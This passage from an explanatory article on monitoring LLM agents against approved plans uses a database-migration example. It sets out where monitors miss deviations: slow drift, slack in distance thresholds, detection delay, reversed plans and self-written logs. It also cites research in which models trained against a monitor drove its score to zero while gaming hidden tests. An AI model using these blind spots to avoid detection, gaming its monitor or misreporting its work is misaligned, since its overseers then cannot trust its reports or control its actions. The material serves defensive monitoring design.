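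GPT-4.1 completed all its payments and scored perfectly on a measure that ignores the order of handoffs. Its average transition score was 99.96%, which corresponds to four or five skipped confirmations in 1,250 runs. This shortcut, which the study calls systematic, was rare for this model, and a monthly average would have hidden it. A rule forbidding payment before confirmation would catch each case.

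Slack also starts afresh with every run. An agent that carries out the 50-step plan daily, with five changes each time, makes about 150 changes a month without an alarm. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, a method that E. S. Page introduced in 1954, can detect this. After each run the monitor computes

S = max(0, S<sub>previous</sub> + d − k),

where d is the number of changes in the run and k is an allowance for normal variation. With an allowance of 3, each run with five changes adds 2, so an alarm set at 9 goes off after the fifth run. The total still counts a skipped check the same as a retry.

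### Thresholds set on honest runs

Suppose 95% of the honest runs of the 50-step plan contain at most five changes, nearly all of them retries. Flagging runs with more than five changes then gives false alarms on about 5% of honest runs, if future runs resemble past ones. They may not if the owner changes the model. In Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a monitor calibrated on one model's healthy runs raised false alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs. After recalibration, it worked well on the second model.

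Even a well-calibrated threshold can miss any number of harmful runs. Calibration fixes the share of honest runs that score above the threshold, but the owner also needs to know the share of harmful runs that score below it, which can't be estimated from honest runs.

In honest runs, most small distances come from harmless accidents. This may not hold if the agent knows the measure, or if its training rewarded a small distance. Such training can favour departures that the measure counts lightly or not at all, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

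Researchers study a similar problem in people, which they call *strategic classification*. Loan applicants, for example, may open or close credit cards to improve their credit scores. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people still try to improve their result when the decision-maker keeps the classifier secret, so an owner shouldn't rely on hiding the measure. The paper's model assumes that each person can change only a limited amount, and an owner can impose a similar limit on an agent through permissions. If the agent's account can delete only the old copy, the agent can't delete another database, however much slack the measure leaves.

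Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a small Llama model to write code and penalised it for high scores on a monitor. In all six training runs that used their two main monitors, the median monitor score ended at zero, but the share of answers that passed the visible test and failed hidden ones ranged from 9% to 94%. They conclude that developers need a separate check of behaviour. The same caution applies to any score that an agent trains on, including distance from a plan, which their monitors didn't measure. For the migration, developers could check the state of the database, provided that nobody also uses that check as a training reward.

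### Trajectory Guard

You can work out which deviations edit distance misses from its formula, but this is much harder when a neural network has learned the score from examples. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a small network to compare an agent's steps with its assigned task, without using an approved plan.

One part of the network turns the text of the task into a list of 128 numbers. A second part reads the steps in order and compresses them into another list of 128 numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the steps from this list. Training minimises

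L = L<sub>contrastive</sub> + 0.5 L<sub>reconstruction</sub>.

The contrastive term moves the list for each task closer to the list for its own steps and further from those for other tasks' steps. The reconstruction term penalises decoder errors, so the network learns what a normal sequence looks like. The network reached an F1 of 0.92 on validation data with both terms, compared with 0.82 with the contrastive term alone and 0.75 with the reconstruction term alone.

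The network was trained on 5,752 good trajectories. To set the threshold and test the detector, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into other good trajectories. In one example, an agent updating a customer's phone contract also searches for new apps to download. The table compares Trajectory Guard with older language models that judged the same trajectories. Current models may do better.

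| Detector | F1 | Time per trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.81 | 892 ms |

Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other. It was at least 17 times as fast as any judge, so a monitor could run it after every step. But its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5% of the good trajectories. If one trajectory in a thousand were faulty, fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real. Its F1 also fell as trajectories got longer, from 0.96 for two to five steps to 0.87 for eleven or more, because the network has to fit every trajectory into 128 numbers, whatever its length.

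Advani used GPT-5 to insert steps, so these tests resemble the export in run 4 more than a skipped check or a late deletion. Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections, where it flagged 86% of 3,802 trajectories from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark that includes attacks, and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither collection contained any good trajectories, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. No agent in the tests adapted its behaviour to the detector, so the results don't show how well the detector would work against deliberate evasion.

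To test which deviations a detector misses, an owner can introduce one kind of change at a time into good runs, such as leaving out a step or altering a target, and record how often the detector flags each kind.

### Matching runs as graphs

Another recent approach treats each run as a graph, with a node for every step and links between related steps. *Hierarchical Credit Assignment for RLVR on Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) uses such graphs to compare a language model's attempts at a problem during training. Its distance combines a comparison of the contents of matched steps with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the internal structure of the graphs. According to *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (2025), this structure can be described by the length of the shortest path between each pair of nodes.

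For the migration, each step can be linked to the next. The distance between run 3 and the plan is then above 0 whether a program matches their steps by name or by position. Matching by name makes the contents agree, but 8 of the 15 pairs of steps are one link closer together or further apart than in the plan. Matching by position makes the structure agree, but two of the six steps have the wrong contents.

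If the links have no direction, however, the measure misses a complete reversal of the plan. In the run R D V M C B, the agent reports first, deletes the old copy before migrating anything and makes the backup last. Every step has the same neighbours as in the plan, so both parts of the distance are 0. Giving the links a direction fixes this. Zhu and colleagues describe another remedy, AILOT, which compares pairs of states a fixed number of steps apart. In the reversed run, "verify, then delete" becomes "delete, then verify", which no longer matches the plan.

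### Detection delay

A correct alarm can still come too late. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes live monitoring as a balance between false alarms and *detection delay*, the time between a change and the alarm. Slack adds to this delay. In run 3, the edit distance to the nearest prefix of the plan rises to 1 at the early deletion and to 2 only at the report. If the owner allows one edit, the alarm comes two steps after the deletion.

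Some monitors can't raise an alarm until a run reaches a minimum length. One monitor in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used windows of 20 turns and ignored the first 20 results, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34. The six-step migration would be over before such a monitor produced its first result.

Dubey's main monitor predicts features of each step from the earlier ones and adds up the prediction errors with a cumulative sum (CUSUM). Its threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. On 771 failed runs from another project, it detected only 4.8%, no better than flagging runs at random. One reason was that 61% of the failures ended within three steps of going wrong, which left the monitor little time to detect them. Among the 53 failures that continued for at least nine steps, it detected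 51%.

Slow drift evaded every monitor Dubey tested that judges each step against the one before, because each step looked normal in that comparison. Comparing the whole prefix (all the steps so far) with the approved plan avoids this problem, because small deviations add up when the reference is fixed. For the same reason, comparing a run with the plan is safer than comparing it with yesterday's run.

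Checking more often catches deviations sooner, but every check may produce a false alarm. If each check on an honest run has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a run checked at each of its 50 steps has about a 40% chance of at least one. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) similarly calculates that, for generated texts of about 120 tokens, keeping false alarms to 1% of texts requires a rate of roughly 0.01% per token. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested a common statistical check that runs after every observation without correcting for the repetition. The check raised false alarms on 67% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 75% in another.

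The edit distance to the nearest prefix doesn't have this problem, because it never falls as the run gets longer. An honest run that exceeds the threshold at any step also exceeds it at the end, so checking after every step adds no false alarms. Dividing by the length of the run so far would remove this advantage. One retry at the third step would give a score of about 0.33 at that point, but only about 0.02 at the end of a 51-step run. The monitor should divide by the length of the whole plan from the start.

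### Sensible changes of plan

An agent sometimes has a good reason to depart from its plan, for example when the backup server is down. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) allows for this by representing each task as a graph with several permitted routes. It measures how often an agent leaves the graph, how often it returns and how many steps the return takes. These measures work well when an agent opens the wrong menu and closes it again. But the agent in run 3 also returns to its plan, since it verifies the new copy after deleting the old one. Even when an agent returns to its plan, a monitor should therefore excuse the departure only if it was reversible.

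tianpan.co's *Plan-and-Execute Is Marketing, Not Contract* (2026), a blog post for developers, recommends sending every deviation through a single function. The function records which step the agent wants to skip or replace, why, and what it will do instead. The post also recommends a limit on replanning, because an agent can keep replacing one failed plan with another.

In the migration, the function should also pause the run until the owner agrees. If every timeout needed her approval, she might soon start approving requests without reading them. She can permit routine changes in advance, such as three retries or a second backup tool, and keep decisions about D for herself. After each approval, the monitor should compare the remaining steps with the amended plan.

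Careful work can also cause false alarms. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected 80 honest runs, 81 that drifted from the task, and 87 that looked consistent but lacked real evidence of progress or continued after the task was complete. They adapted an existing defence system for the comparison, and it raised an alarm on about 97% of the honest runs because it often treated careful checking as a reason to intervene.

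The monitor built by He and colleagues compares each prefix of a run with the role, goal and evidence that the task allows. A language model describes each step, and fixed formulas add up the deviations. With the two larger of the three language models tested, its F1 for detecting drift was above 93% on every benchmark, and it left at least 95.8% of honest runs unflagged.

### Records that the agent writes

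If an agent writes its own record, a distance of 0 shows only that its account matches the plan. On runs that only looked consistent, He and colleagues' monitor had a median F1 of 18.2% across all benchmarks and models. It reached 98.4% with GPT-4o on desktop tasks, where finishing the work usually changes something visible. The financial and clinical tasks consisted mostly of reading and reasoning, so the monitor had to rely on the agent's reports of its findings. He and colleagues argue that changing the threshold can't make up for evidence that the environment doesn't provide.

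A record can also include dependencies that nobody observed. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) labels each dependency between an agent's steps as observed in the record, declared through added logging, or inferred from an assumption. Suppose the backup check found the file damaged and the agent deleted the old copy anyway. A program that infers dependencies from the order of the steps would still record that the deletion relied on the check. The owner should accept only observed evidence that the conditions for a deletion were met.

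The tool server should write the log, and the agent's account should not have permission to change it. If entries are numbered consecutively, removing one leaves a gap. The owner can also compare the log with the database's own records. If the database shows two deletions and the tool log shows only one, the other deletion happened outside the monitored route.

Even an accurate log can contain a wrong answer. Dubey notes that the agent's record alone can't reveal when a tool has returned a believable but wrong number. To check the migration, the owner could count the customers in both copies herself.

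### A combined monitor for the migration

Adding a similar measure may not help much. Dubey compared the main monitor with a simpler statistical one on 1,002 runs with deliberately inserted failures. The main monitor caught 645 failures, the simpler one caught another 57, and both missed 300. Combining different kinds of checks can help more. On one dataset, a Gemini judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted information. The main monitor caught all the cases with corrupted information.

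Exact checks did best where the task allowed them. Dubey's checks recalculated the agent's final total from the tool results and confirmed that it made every required call. They caught 96% of failures with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey designed the checks after looking at failures in those runs, but they still caught 93% of failures on 120 new runs, with no false alarms. Many jobs, unlike these tasks, have no total to recalculate. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* also recommends combining checks on a plan's structure with checks on individual actions.

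The owner of the database could combine four parts:

- Rules decide whether each proposed call may run. D needs a successful backup check and a successful verification since the latest migration, and its target must be the old copy. Tools outside the six can't run.
- Alignment compares the run with the net that allows C and M in either order, and shows which steps are missing, extra or out of place.
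- State checks read the database and the network log directly. Before D, they compare the number of customers in the two copies. After D, they confirm that the old copy is gone, that all other databases still exist, that no copy has left the company and that nobody new has access.
- A clock blocks D before 6 p.m. and alerts the owner at midnight if the old copy still exists. It doesn't block a late deletion.

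| Run | First response | What alignment adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1: verifies twice | None | One extra V |
| 2: skips the backup check | The rules block D | C is missing |
| 3: deletes before verifying | The rules block D | D comes before V |
| 4: exports data | The rules block X | X is not in the plan |
| 5: deletes the wrong database | The rules block D | Nothing, because the tool names match |
| 6: deletes two days late | The clock alerts the owner at midnight | Nothing, because the order matches |

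A run should pass if the agent acts in good faith but untidily. Suppose the first backup times out, the agent migrates before checking the second one, and verification finds missing records. The agent then migrates and verifies again, which gives B B M C V M V D R. The normalised edit distance is 0.33, the same as for the early deletion in run 3. The combined monitor lets the run finish because D follows a good backup and a successful verification of the latest migration. The alignment lists three extra steps, which the owner can read the next day.

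The state checks matter when a tool reports a wrong result. If V reports success but the new copy has 9,940 customers and the old one has 10,000, the rules would permit the deletion, but comparing the two copies would stop it.

False alarms can add up. If each of the four parts wrongly stopped 1% of honest runs, together they could stop up to 4%. This design uses alignment only to explain what happened, never to stop a run, so alignment adds no interruptions. The owner can keep customer data out of the agent's report by making the report tool accept only the number of records moved, the time of each step and the result of each check.
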